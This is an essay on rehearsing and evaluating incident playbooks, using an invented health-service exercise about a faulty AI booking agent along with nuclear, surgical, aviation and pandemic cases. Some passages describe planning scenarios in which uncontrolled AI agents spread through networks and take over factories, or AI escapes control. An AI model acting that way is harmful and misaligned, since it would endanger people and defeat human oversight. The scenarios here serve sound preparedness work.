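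From December 1982 the NRC required every plant to submit a package explaining how it would upgrade its procedures, and the NRC prepared criteria for its own inspectors. General Physics Corporation's *Procedures Generation Package* for the Vermont Yankee plant has separate programmes for verification, validation and training. The separation is sensible because the work suits different people. For example, an operator with 20 years' experience may complete a faulty procedure by filling in a missing step from memory without noticing the omission.

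Plants could choose among several methods, and each has an equivalent for the health service.

| Method | What people do | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk check | A reviewer compares the playbook, line by line, with contracts, manuals and contact lists | Wrong names, missing steps, contradictions | Whether anyone can follow it under pressure |
| Tabletop | The people with roles talk through a fictional event | Two people who each think the other decides | How long a step takes, since "I suspend the agent" takes two seconds to say |
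| Walk-through | An engineer goes to the real console and points to each control without using it | A different label, an expired password, a locked door | What the system does after someone uses the control |
| Simulator | Staff carry out the steps on a working copy while the event unfolds | Real times, slips, and steps that get in each other's way | Faults that the builders of the copy did not think of |

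In the early 1980s many plants had only a simulator of another plant, so they needed walk-throughs for the controls that differed. The health service can run its agent on a test copy of the booking system. That copy will probably have fewer records and tidier logs than the live system, which makes odd changes easier to spot there.

These requirements did not guarantee good procedures. In 1989 the NRC reported on inspections of 29 plants and described many remaining problems, most of which came from weak writers' guides, the way plants produced the procedures, poor verification and validation, or training. Plants had been running checking programmes for years by then, so having a programme is little evidence of its quality.

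### From a tabletop to a full-scale exercise

American emergency planners take their terms from the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), a doctrine that the Federal Emergency Management Agency publishes. It divides exercises into those in which people talk and those in which they act. Seminars, workshops, tabletops and games belong to the talking kind. The others, from the simplest to the most demanding, are:

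- Drill: one team carries out one task. In the health service, an engineer withdraws the agent's write access on the test copy.
- Functional exercise: several teams do their real jobs in real time, but planners simulate the event and any movement of people or equipment. The duty officer, engineer and supplier respond to a fictional fault from their usual desks.
- Full-scale exercise: many organisations respond as they would in a real event, with real people and equipment. Clinics in one region switch to telephone booking for a morning.

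NIST's guide to exercises for computer emergencies, Special Publication 800-84 (2006), concentrates on tabletop and functional exercises. It distinguishes exercises, which are for people, from tests, which check whether equipment works. Restoring a backup to see whether it opens, for example, is a test and needs no scenario or facilitator.

Organisations usually start with simple exercises and work up to larger ones, which saves money and avoids embarrassment. A tabletop exercise takes a dozen health service staff an afternoon. A full-scale exercise could delay real patients, so the service should hold one only after simpler exercises no longer reveal basic mistakes. Some steps may never be worth testing at full scale. For example, the service should not shut down its live booking system for two days as a test.

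### Planning an exercise

Exercise planners begin by setting objectives. A vague objective such as "Test our readiness for AI incidents" causes trouble later because evaluators have nothing to measure. They can measure a specific one, such as "The engineer suspends the agent at every hospital within 10 minutes of the trigger", and planners can use it to identify the staff and systems they need.

The planners then choose a scenario. It should be plausible to the participants, who will otherwise spend the first half-hour arguing that it could never happen. It should also test the parts of the playbook that worry the planners most. For example, if they are unsure who makes decisions when the director is away, the scenario should have the director away.

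Players then receive new information at set times. Planners call each piece an inject and list them all in a schedule that gives the time, the message, who receives it and what response the playbook calls for. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, prepared such a schedule for an exercise linked to the AI Action Summit. In the scenario, attackers gain initial access to an AI supplier's systems at 2.30 pm. At 4 pm they compromise an office service and cause a major data leak, and at 5 pm they publish the data and disrupt critical work. Facilitators are instructed in the briefing not to give players the storyline. The exercise can't test how well players detect a leak if they already know it is coming.

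Evaluators watch and take notes but do not help. Each should follow one part of the response, using a form that lists the expected steps and has space to record when each happened. They should take times from system logs where they can, because players tend to remember acting sooner than they did. Other staff, whom HSEEP calls controllers, deliver the injects and stop anyone from mistaking the exercise for a real event, for instance by making sure that every message begins with the word "exercise".

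Players and evaluators discuss the exercise as soon as it ends, while they still remember the reasons for their actions, and an after-action report follows. Under the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), evaluators grade each task on a four-point scale, from performed without difficulty to not performed at all, and then find the cause of any problems. If an engineer was slow because only the day shift had a password, evaluators should record that as the cause. An improvement plan lists each correction with an owner and a deadline, and a later exercise tests whether the correction worked.

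Small organisations can use templates and tools for much of this work. CISA's *Information Technology CTEP Situation Manual* (2025) is a template for a tabletop exercise, with blanks for details such as the exercise's title and sponsor. The Center for Internet Security (CIS, 2025) suggests that state and local governments with little time, staff or money use generative AI to write scenarios, but adds that useful results depend on detailed data and prompts. The health service should be careful about which details of its network it types into such a tool, and should ask someone who did not write the playbook to review the scenario.

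### CISA's exercises on AI incidents

The best-documented case of exercises shaping an AI playbook comes from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which CISA plans with companies and other agencies. On 13 June 2024, CISA held a four-hour tabletop exercise with more than 50 AI experts at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. It was the federal government's first with private companies on AI security incidents. Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services took part, along with the FBI, the National Security Agency and others. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reports that 15 companies participated and that cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

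Participants worked through a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. The exercise had three modules, and much of it dealt with basic questions: what counts as an AI incident, what information companies and agencies need from each other, and how they should work together. Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, told CyberScoop that one aim was to agree on vocabulary with companies that were new to this kind of cooperation.

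The clearest gain was a better list of contacts. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports Romans as saying that the exercise helped CISA work out whom to call at each company after an AI incident, and helped companies work out whom to call in government. Participants also told Axios that an attack on an AI-enabled system would need a different playbook from a typical hack. Company executives praised the exercise, but their comments appeared in CISA's own press release, which was unlikely to include criticism.

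The second exercise tested a draft. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, it included AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that were building AI into their work. This was a good order, because the first exercise collected problems before anyone had become attached to a text, and the second showed the draft to organisations that might have to use it. A power company may know much less about AI than OpenAI does, so it is better placed to notice the passages that only a specialist can follow.

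In January 2025, CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* and said that about 150 specialists had contributed through the two exercises. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. It includes a checklist of details to report, and describes what CISA may do with a report, who else may receive it, and the legal protections for companies that share information. CISA promised to update the playbook regularly.

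This is narrower than the playbook the health service needs. It helps a company decide what to tell the government, but it doesn't cover when to suspend an AI system or who may order the suspension. Sharing is also voluntary, so a company can choose to stay silent.

Outsiders can't tell how much the exercises changed the text. At the time of the first one, CISA planned to call the document the *AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook* and publish it by the end of 2024. It appeared a few weeks late without "Incident" in the title, and CISA seems not to have explained the change. CISA did not release the first exercise's scenario at the time, although its page on the series now offers exercise scenarios. Neither AI exercise seems to have a public after-action report, although CISA published one in September 2024 for a different exercise, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024). Without such a report, another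 organisation can reuse the playbook but can't learn which steps confused people or which problems CISA left unsolved.

### Exercises that explore a crisis

Some exercises begin without a playbook and are meant to find out what one should contain. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have run a series called "Day After AGI", in which players act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but usually means AI that can match people at every intellectual task.) *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario over two months, starting in spring 2025.

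Each run of the exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation. Between 10 and 16 players sit as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories. In both turns, the players hear a briefing, discuss options drafted by their fictional staff, and recommend a course of action.

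In every run, players wanted to know who had caused the incident before they chose a response. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting alone, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it in the same week, so a wrong guess would be very damaging.

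This is the difficulty with event-based planning on the largest scale, but the players did find some actions that made sense whoever was responsible. They would strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could write a playbook for those actions now and leave the diplomacy for later.

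Players also doubted that the government could shut down selected machines across the country. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, who owned them or whether anyone could switch them off remotely. In two runs they raised security and civil rights concerns about building shutdown switches into large numbers of products. They concluded that the country lacked both a detailed response plan and the means to carry one out.

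Smith and colleagues have good evidence that informed people under some time pressure kept running into the same gaps, but less evidence about how a real committee would behave. Of the 50 places across the four runs, current or former principals filled seven and other current or former government staff filled ten. Analysts, mostly senior, filled the other 33, and in one run nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The team adjusted the scenario slightly between runs and counted needs it inferred from the discussion as well as those that players stated. Players did not have to prepare, so some may have been unaware of existing plans.

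A Canadian workshop covered broader questions. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a research institute, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, brought together about 30 people in Ottawa for a day, including security officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five scenarios for 2030 that participants considered. In one, AI progress has stalled. In another, AI is more advanced and mostly obeys its users, but society has become fragile. In two more, AI far exceeds human ability but can be controlled; several rivals have it in one, and a single actor has it in the other. In the last, AI that capable escapes control.

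The main conclusion was that governments should prepare for all five scenarios, including the possibility of AI at or beyond human level within five years. Participants also recommended deciding in advance where to limit automation, for example in launching nuclear missiles. These recommendations concern strategy. Participants didn't have to make decisions under time pressure or test a playbook, so the workshop can't show whether Canada could respond to any of the scenarios. It could still help officials choose scenarios for an exercise that tests this.

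In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with American intelligence agencies, offers a much smaller exercise. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes situation. In one version, a data scientist finds bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave international consequences. There is no attacker, and the tool is running normally. Players must decide whether to trust a result they need immediately.

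That makes it complement CISA's exercises, which concentrated on security. In a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, In-Q-Tel and its partner found that 95% involved no attacker. The true share may be lower, since victims often keep attacks quiet and the cases end in 2021, before AI agents were common. Even so, an organisation that rehearses only for attacks is probably unprepared for most of the incidents it will have.

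Brennen also warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, and recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before it is used. The health service has planned mostly for hours without the agent, but ten eight-hour days without it would leave 280,000 people waiting for a booking. A tabletop exercise that ends when the engineer suspends the agent would not test how the service handles this backlog.

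### Measures and small numbers

"The exercise went well" is hard to compare with last year's exercise. The health service can record a few figures each time:

- Time to triage: from the first sign of trouble until someone sets a severity level.
- Time to decision: from the moment the trigger's conditions hold until someone with authority chooses an option.
- Time to contain: from the same moment until the agent stops changing records.
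- Steps missed: the number of required steps that nobody took, with the most important ones named.

Evaluators need to agree beforehand on when to start timing each response. If one starts the clock when a clerk first complains and another when the duty officer reads the complaint, their times may differ by 20 minutes for the same response. They should also judge whether the decision was sensible, because players assessed only on speed will learn to make quick, bad decisions.

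Even good figures support only weak conclusions when there are few exercises. Suppose that a team suspends the agent within the time limit in ten drills out of ten. Let p be the true probability that it fails in a drill, and assume that p stays the same and that the drills are independent. The probability of ten successes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this probability equal to 5%:

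(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A team that fails about one drill in four still has a 5% chance of passing all 10. For n drills, the failure rate that leaves a 5% chance of a perfect record is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Drills without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

One failure in ten drills raises the limit from 26% to about 39%. No organisation will hold 59 full-scale exercises, but an engineer can suspend an agent on a test copy 59 times in a few weeks. It makes sense to repeat the quick, critical steps often and to use the rare large exercises to find out how people work together.

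The calculation also flatters most teams, because real drills are neither independent nor identical. Ten drills with the same engineer on weekday mornings show little about a new colleague at three o'clock on a Sunday. Mehta deals with a similar problem in measuring how thoroughly testers have attacked an AI model. Each tester's hours count for less if the tester lacks independence or has limited access to the model:

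CRTH = Σ hᵢ × ιᵢ × αᵢ

CRTH stands for Cumulative Red-Team Hours. For each tester i, h is the number of hours, ι (iota) is independence and α (alpha) is access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, full access counts as 1 and access only through the public interface as 0.2. Forty hours by an insider with an independence score of 0.5 and public access would therefore count as 4 hours, while ten hours by a fully independent tester with full access would count as 10. Mehta would also discount hours spent on weaknesses that others have already examined. The health service could weigh its drills in a similar way without the formula, giving more weight to a drill that an outsider designed and less to the sixth repeat of a familiar scenario.

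None of these measures shows that a playbook improves a response, because exercises rarely include a comparison group working without a playbook. Researchers have tested medical checklists in controlled trials, but they have tested crisis playbooks this way much less often.

### Why exercises can mislead

Planners have reasons to make an exercise easy. They want busy people to come back next year, and the person who wrote the playbook often writes the scenario too. This can produce a script in which every inject matches a response listed in the playbook, the logs are complete and the supplier answers the phone immediately. If a player proposes something unexpected, the facilitator steers the discussion back to the schedule.

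An outside scenario writer helps, as do injects that contradict each other. Some exercises should also have an opponent who can adapt to what the defenders do. Mehta's proposal for AI companies would test its arrangements this way, with a red team attacking and a blue team defending. This format suits attacks better than malfunctions, but a red team could also play a faulty agent by choosing which records it changes next as the exercise goes on.

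Leaders often miss exercises and send a deputy, who guesses what the leader would want, and the group records a decision in five minutes. In a real incident, the leader may want a legal opinion first. The service should therefore hold at least some exercises with the director present, and be clear about what the others can't show. Exercises that deliberately exclude the director are equally useful, because the deputy then has to decide rather than guess. The director's attendance should be planned in either case, because an exercise that switches between the two arrangements by accident tests neither properly.

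An exercise is largely wasted if nobody acts on its findings. In October 2016 the British government rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and the report that followed concluded that the country's plans were not sufficient for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. The exercise found this weakness more than three years before Covid-19 arrived, but the Covid-19 Inquiry later criticised the failure to learn from exercises of this kind.

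Corrections can lapse because they need money from next year's budget, because the person responsible changes jobs, or because the report says that communications "should be strengthened" and nobody can tell whether that has happened. Secrecy makes them easier to forget. The marking on CISA's situation manual lets recipients share it with peers and partner organisations but not with the public. Hiding a list of weaknesses from attackers is sensible, but it also means that few outsiders can ask about progress. A reasonable compromise is to publish the number of corrections, their deadlines and how many remain open, while keeping the technical details private.

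### An exercise at the health service

The service starts with a desk check and discovers that the supplier's night number reaches a sales office. In a walk-through the next day, the engineer can't find the control for "write access" because the console labels it "edit rights". The planners correct both problems and hold a functional exercise on a test copy of the booking system. The service, events and figures are invented.

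The planners have two objectives. The agent should lose its write access everywhere within 15 minutes of the trigger, and within 40 minutes of asking, the team should find someone who can order a shutdown. The planners have told the director of operations not to answer the phone. They have also given the test agent a key that isn't on the engineers' list, as a supplier might do in an update. The times below are in hours and minutes from the start.

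| Time | New information | What the playbook requires | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The log shows four unrequested changes | The duty officer informs the director | Leaves the director a message |
| 0:12 | A clerk reports that a patient's allergy has vanished | The officer may suspend the agent at that hospital | Waits for another report |
| 0:25 | A clerk at a second hospital reports altered records | The officer activates the playbook, and the engineer suspends the agent everywhere | Suspends it at 0:56 |
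| 1:11 | Changes have continued for 15 minutes after the suspension | The engineer cancels all the agent's keys and asks for a shutdown | Cancels the seven keys on the list by 1:20, but changes continue |
| 1:20 | The director does not answer | The officer tries the deputy after 20 minutes | Tries the deputy at 1:55, who orders a shutdown at 2:05 |
| 2:30 | A caller who sounds like the director wants the agent's access restored | The engineer calls back on the printed number | Calls back, gets no answer and refuses |

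The suspension took 31 minutes from the trigger, twice the target. The officer took six minutes to recognise that the trigger's conditions were met and three to reach the engineer. The engineer then spent 12 minutes protecting the last clean backup before starting the suspension, which took the expected ten. Protecting the backup first was a step in the playbook, but nobody had added that time to the option's entry. Someone might have caught this in a careful desk check, since both facts were on paper.

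The team narrowly met its other objective. The officer found a decision-maker after 35 minutes only because the deputy answered at once. If the deputy had taken the full 20 minutes to answer, the wait would have been 55 minutes. The deputy then spent ten minutes asking how the kidney unit would rearrange dialysis, and nobody knew.

The shutdown takes another 45 minutes, so the agent would have stopped at 2:50, or 145 minutes after the trigger. If harm starts at £50,000 and doubles every two hours, it reaches about £116,000 by then. With a complete list of keys, the engineer would have stopped the agent at 1:20, and the harm would have been about £69,000. The missing key therefore mattered more than the slow suspension, although most of the discussion was about the suspension.

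The evaluators also count three missed steps. Nobody recorded the time of the suspension, and nobody called the national cyber authority when the incident reached level 3. Most seriously, nobody sent the wards the message about allergies, because the officer was on the telephone for most of the first hour.

| Finding | Correction | Owner | Deadline | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the backup delayed the suspension | Suspend first, unless the nightly copy is due within an hour | Head of engineering | 1 week | Monthly drill on the test copy |
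| The list of keys was incomplete | Compare the supplier's list with the records system's own list after every update | Contract manager | 1 month | After the next update |
| The officer waited too long for the director | Forward unanswered calls to the deputy after 20 minutes | Director | 2 weeks | Unannounced call at night |
| The wards received no allergy message | Give the job to the press officer on call | Head of communications | 2 weeks | Next functional exercise |
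| Nobody knew what a shutdown would do to dialysis | Add the kidney unit's paper schedule to the shutdown page | Medical director | 1 month | Tabletop with the unit |

Six weeks later, the planners hold a second functional exercise, without warning and with a different shift. This time the team suspends the agent 16 minutes after the trigger, still one minute over the target, and the engineer finds and cancels all eight keys. The press officer sends the allergy message within five minutes, but to a mailing list that leaves out temporary nurses. The head of communications gets two weeks to fix the list.

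## Evidence that prepared procedures help, and how they fail

The health service's second exercise went better than its first, but that may be because the second shift was quicker. Medical researchers have compared teams with and without written procedures in operating rooms, where a large hospital has frequent crises but any one doctor rarely sees one.

In 1924 the Philadelphia surgeon William Wayne Babcock proposed hanging a list of steps for cardiac arrest on the operating-room wall and drilling staff in its use. The idea did not spread widely in medicine over the next 60 years, as Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues recount in *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery* (2024). Their project produced 12 checklists for emergencies during surgery. Two of them start from a symptom (dangerously low blood pressure or low oxygen), so the team can use them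 when it doesn't know the cause.

### The surgical-crisis trial

To test the checklists, the researchers put 17 operating-room teams from three Boston-area hospitals through 106 crises in a simulated operating room. The crises included massive bleeding, cardiac arrest and severe allergic reactions. Each team handled a randomly chosen half of its scenarios with the checklists at hand and the other half from memory. Doctors then watched the recordings and scored 47 key steps as done or not done.

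In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (Arriaga et al., 2013), teams missed 6% of the steps when they had the checklists and 23% when they did not. At those rates, a team carrying out all 47 steps once would miss about three with the checklists instead of 11. After adjustment for the hospital, the scenario, and learning and fatigue during the day, the risk of missing a step with a checklist was 0.28 times the risk without one (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42).

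All 17 teams did better with the checklists. If the checklists had made no difference, and each team had been equally likely to do better with or without them, the chance of this result would have been about 1 in 131,000 (2¹⁷). Each team was compared with itself, so differences in skill between teams can't explain the result. The presence of cameras can't explain it either, because they recorded the teams both with and without the checklists.

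But the trial took place in a simulator, included few surgeons, and measured whether teams followed steps rather than whether patients survived. The scored steps, and presumably the checklists, came from medical guidelines, so the trial partly measured whether people do what is on a list in front of them. Getting people to follow a list is still valuable if the guidelines are right, and cardiac arrest has been studied for decades. The reviewers could probably see which teams were using a checklist, but an outside doctor who did not know the study's purpose checked a 15% sample.

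Some participants used the checklists at first but stopped later in the crisis. Others asked who should read the list aloud, and whether to use it at the first sign of trouble or only when the team had run out of ideas. The health service should settle these questions too. Its duty officer spent most of the first hour of the first exercise on the phone, so someone else should probably read out the steps.

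There is much less evidence from real emergencies. Six to nine months after a medical centre and a group of hospitals put the checklists in their operating rooms, 83% of staff who answered a survey knew they were there, and 17% had been involved in a case that used them. But only 19% of staff replied, and those who had used the checklists may have been more likely to answer. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* notes that researchers have studied crisis checklists mainly in simulation. It cites two more studies that also found a benefit. In one, on a simulated surgical ward, teams missed 10% of critical steps with a written aid and 33% without.

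### A routine checklist in real hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has been tried on real patients, but it is for routine use. Staff go through its 19 items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and allergies and check that antibiotics have been given in time.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a checklist for surgery. Deaths fell by nearly half. Many other hospitals then adopted the checklist, and Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) found no significant fall in deaths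 or complications there.

| | Eight hospitals worldwide | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in the analysis | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Patients who went home the same day | About 10% | About 61% |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

The checklist may have had an effect in Ontario even though the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. The odds of death afterwards were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03, so the result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise. If the checklist caused the whole observed difference, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months (0.06% of 106,370). But the interval rules out a fall close to the size of the one in the eight hospitals.

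One explanation is that staff in Ontario often ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals reported that they used the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial published with the study. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only among the patients in those operations. This evidence is weaker than it appears because staff may skip the checklist when a patient is already dying, which would make completed checklists more common among healthier patients.

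Differences in training may also explain the result. Ontario did not require formal team training, whereas most of the other studies that found large benefits combined a checklist with extensive training or a broader safety programme. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the quality may have varied.

The eight-hospital study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and people often work more carefully when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found similar results whether or not an observer was in the room, but staff knew about the study either way. Hospitals whose results improve are also more likely to publish them.

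The eight hospitals also had more room to improve. At one of them, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. In the study's high-income hospitals, which are the fairer comparison with Ontario, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that was not statistically significant.

The dispute continued after 2014. In an article on Longwoods, doctors who had helped to introduce the checklist in Canada objected to the Ontario study's method and conclusions. Two of them had worked on the eight-hospital study. The checklist probably helps most where staff often miss important steps and actually use it to catch them, but it is much harder for a government to make staff use the checklist attentively than to make them fill it in.

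### What studies of exercises measure

Emergency exercises have a larger literature but weaker evidence. Pek, Quah and colleagues (2023) screened 5,488 articles for *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* and found 20 studies that met their criteria, all observational. They sorted the measurements into four levels that training researchers often use, and some studies used more than one level.

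| Level | Question | Studies, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Did participants find the exercise useful and realistic? | 7 |
| Learning | Did people or systems meet a standard, such as sorting casualties correctly? | 15 |
| Behaviour | How well did people carry out their tasks in a real event? | 1 |
| Results | What happened to the patients in a real event? | 1 |

The last two rows come from the same study. It examined the response to a school shooting in Highlands Ranch, Colorado, that happened six months after a full-scale exercise. Such evidence is rare because disasters are rare, and a single event can't show how the responders would have done without the exercise.

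Pek and colleagues consider exercises "generally effective", but they could not combine the results of the 20 studies because the measures differed too much. Eleven of the studies did not mention a discussion after the exercise. *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents*, a systematic review from February 2026, covers 17 observational studies. The studies report gains in skills and teamwork, often lasting up to six months, but the reviewers rated their risk of bias as high to very high.

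Many studies also rely on people's ratings of themselves. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control*, a review, includes an American study in which 120 participants rated their own skills at an average of 2.2 out of 5 before the training and 4.0 afterwards. At a later follow-up the average was 4.3, but only 59 people answered, and those who had found the training useless may have been less likely to reply. Higher ratings may also mean that participants were better prepared, or only that they enjoyed the training.

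Some reviewers endorse exercises more strongly than their evidence supports. In *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, Mahdi and Jafri have "no doubt" that exercises are an excellent tool, but also call for more rigorous evaluation. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) found only 15 studies on how to improve public health exercises, mostly of tabletop exercises, and also call for more rigorous research.

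Some evidence suggests that organisations with little money can still run useful exercises. In an Emergo Train System exercise, whiteboards stand for hospital departments and symbols stand for casualties and staff. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System*, conclude that it teaches much the same things as live exercises and that the learning carried over to a real emergency. Their evidence came from only seven such exercises, and they did not assess the quality of the studies. I think their conclusion is a good reason to start with cheap exercises, but it doesn't prove that they are enough.

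### A checklist for a higher altitude

On 15 January 2009 a US Airways Airbus A320 flew into a flock of Canada geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost nearly all their thrust at about 2,800 feet. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived.

The first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, had turned to the checklist for the failure of both engines. Airbus had designed it for failures above 20,000 feet, where a crew has much more time to restart an engine. The checklist was three pages long, and the steps for landing on water were towards the end. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the crew had time for only about a third of it.

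Sullenberger had meanwhile started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, without waiting for the checklist. The NTSB considered this critical because it kept the aircraft's electrical power and flight-control protections working. The crew would not have reached that step in time by following the checklist in order. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers and airlines prepare a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude.

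The health service's playbook has a similar weakness. Its 40-minute limit for finding someone who can order a shutdown is tolerable if harm doubles every two hours, but harm that doubles every ten minutes would grow sixteenfold during the wait. The planners should state on the first page how fast they expect harm to grow, and say which steps staff may skip if it grows faster.

### A playbook from the previous administration

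In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, staff at the US National Security Council finished a 69-page playbook for the early response to dangerous infectious diseases. It listed the agencies responsible and the questions officials should ask at each stage, such as whether health workers had enough protective equipment. Unlike Britain's influenza strategy, it covered many diseases, and it named novel coronaviruses among the possible threats.

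The White House made little use of the National Security Council's pandemic playbook when Covid-19 arrived in 2020. Politico reported that March that former officials and the administration gave different explanations. The former officials said they had briefed the incoming Trump administration on the playbook in 2017. It then stayed with the council's global health directorate, which the administration broke up in 2018. On their account, this removed the people who knew the playbook and would have insisted on using it, and the government was late with steps such as buying protective equipment.

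The administration replied that it knew of the playbook but considered it dated, and that newer plans, including a 2018 national biodefence strategy, had replaced it. Officials said their own plan was more detailed and drew on the playbook's lessons.

Both accounts could be true, since a government can formally replace an old plan and then neglect the new one too. The administration's defence would be stronger if it could point to steps in the newer plans that it carried out on time. Its critics can't show how much difference the playbook would have made, because a list of good questions doesn't supply masks or tests.

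The change of government probably mattered a great deal. The two advisers who wrote the "Break the Glass" memo were still at the Treasury when the banks needed rescuing a few months later, whereas the pandemic playbook was handed from one party's government to its rival's. The health service can ask each new director to sign the playbook in the first month and take part in a tabletop exercise. If the service withdraws a playbook, it should mark every copy with the name of its replacement.

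### Plans that reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke argues in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that organisations sometimes write "fantasy documents", plans with little chance of working. They cover events the planners have little or no experience with, such as evacuating cities before a nuclear war. They mainly serve to persuade regulators, the public and sometimes the organisation itself that the danger is under control.

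Planners can make an unfamiliar event seem manageable by comparing it to a familiar one. For example, they may treat a nuclear evacuation as a larger hurricane evacuation, even though drivers might behave very differently and have nowhere safe to go.

Clarke also discusses plans for oil spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The response was slow, and crews recovered little of the oil. The industry's plans had implied that it could handle a very large spill, but nobody had ever cleaned up one of that size in open water.

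Clarke's argument is hard to test because a fantasy document is easier to identify after a disaster than before one. A plan that a company writes to satisfy a regulator may still contain useful information, such as correct telephone numbers. The first plan for any new danger has to rely on guesses, but refusing to write it would not make anyone safer.

Still, a reviewer can apply his argument by asking, for each promise in a playbook, who has done this before and on what scale. The health service's engineers have suspended the agent many times on a test copy, so they have good grounds for their estimate of ten minutes. Nobody has shut down the live booking system, so the 45 minutes in that entry is a guess and should be labeled as one. Otherwise the board may assume both figures are equally reliable and decide that it doesn't need to pay for anything better.

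### Procedure and improvisation

These failures might be a reason to rely on responders' judgement instead, because real events rarely match the plan and a written procedure can hinder the response. *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids* warns that checklists may make clinicians feel restricted, and that choosing the wrong one may affect the whole team's performance.

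The surgical-crisis trial is the best evidence against relying on improvisation. Its participants were trained professionals, and they still missed almost a quarter of the key steps when they worked from memory. People under stress forget things they know well, and improvising doesn't help them remember.

The better choice depends partly on how often people pick the right procedure. Suppose a team misses 6% of the necessary steps with the right checklist, 23% from memory and, to invent a figure, 50% with the wrong checklist. If q is the probability of picking the right one, using a checklist is better on average when

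6q + 50(1 − q) < 23,

which gives q > 27/44, or about 61%. A team that can recognise a cardiac arrest will easily pass this threshold. A team that faces an unfamiliar AI fault might not, which is another reason to start a playbook from a symptom that staff can recognise.

However, responders can use more than one approach during an incident. On flight 1549, Skiles worked through the checklist while Sullenberger flew the aircraft and took an important step out of order. The NTSB credited their teamwork. Airlines train crews to work as a team, so both pilots had practiced dividing the work even though they had never rehearsed this event.

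Rehearsal can also give people the contacts and equipment they need when a plan fails. On 11 September 2001, New York City lost its emergency operations centre at 7 World Trade Center. Officials set up a replacement at Pier 92 on the Hudson, where the city had planned to hold a bioterrorism exercise the next day. The sociologists James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf describe the response as a mixture of preparation and improvisation. Although the city had no plan for losing the centre in this way, its staff knew one another and knew what such a centre needed.

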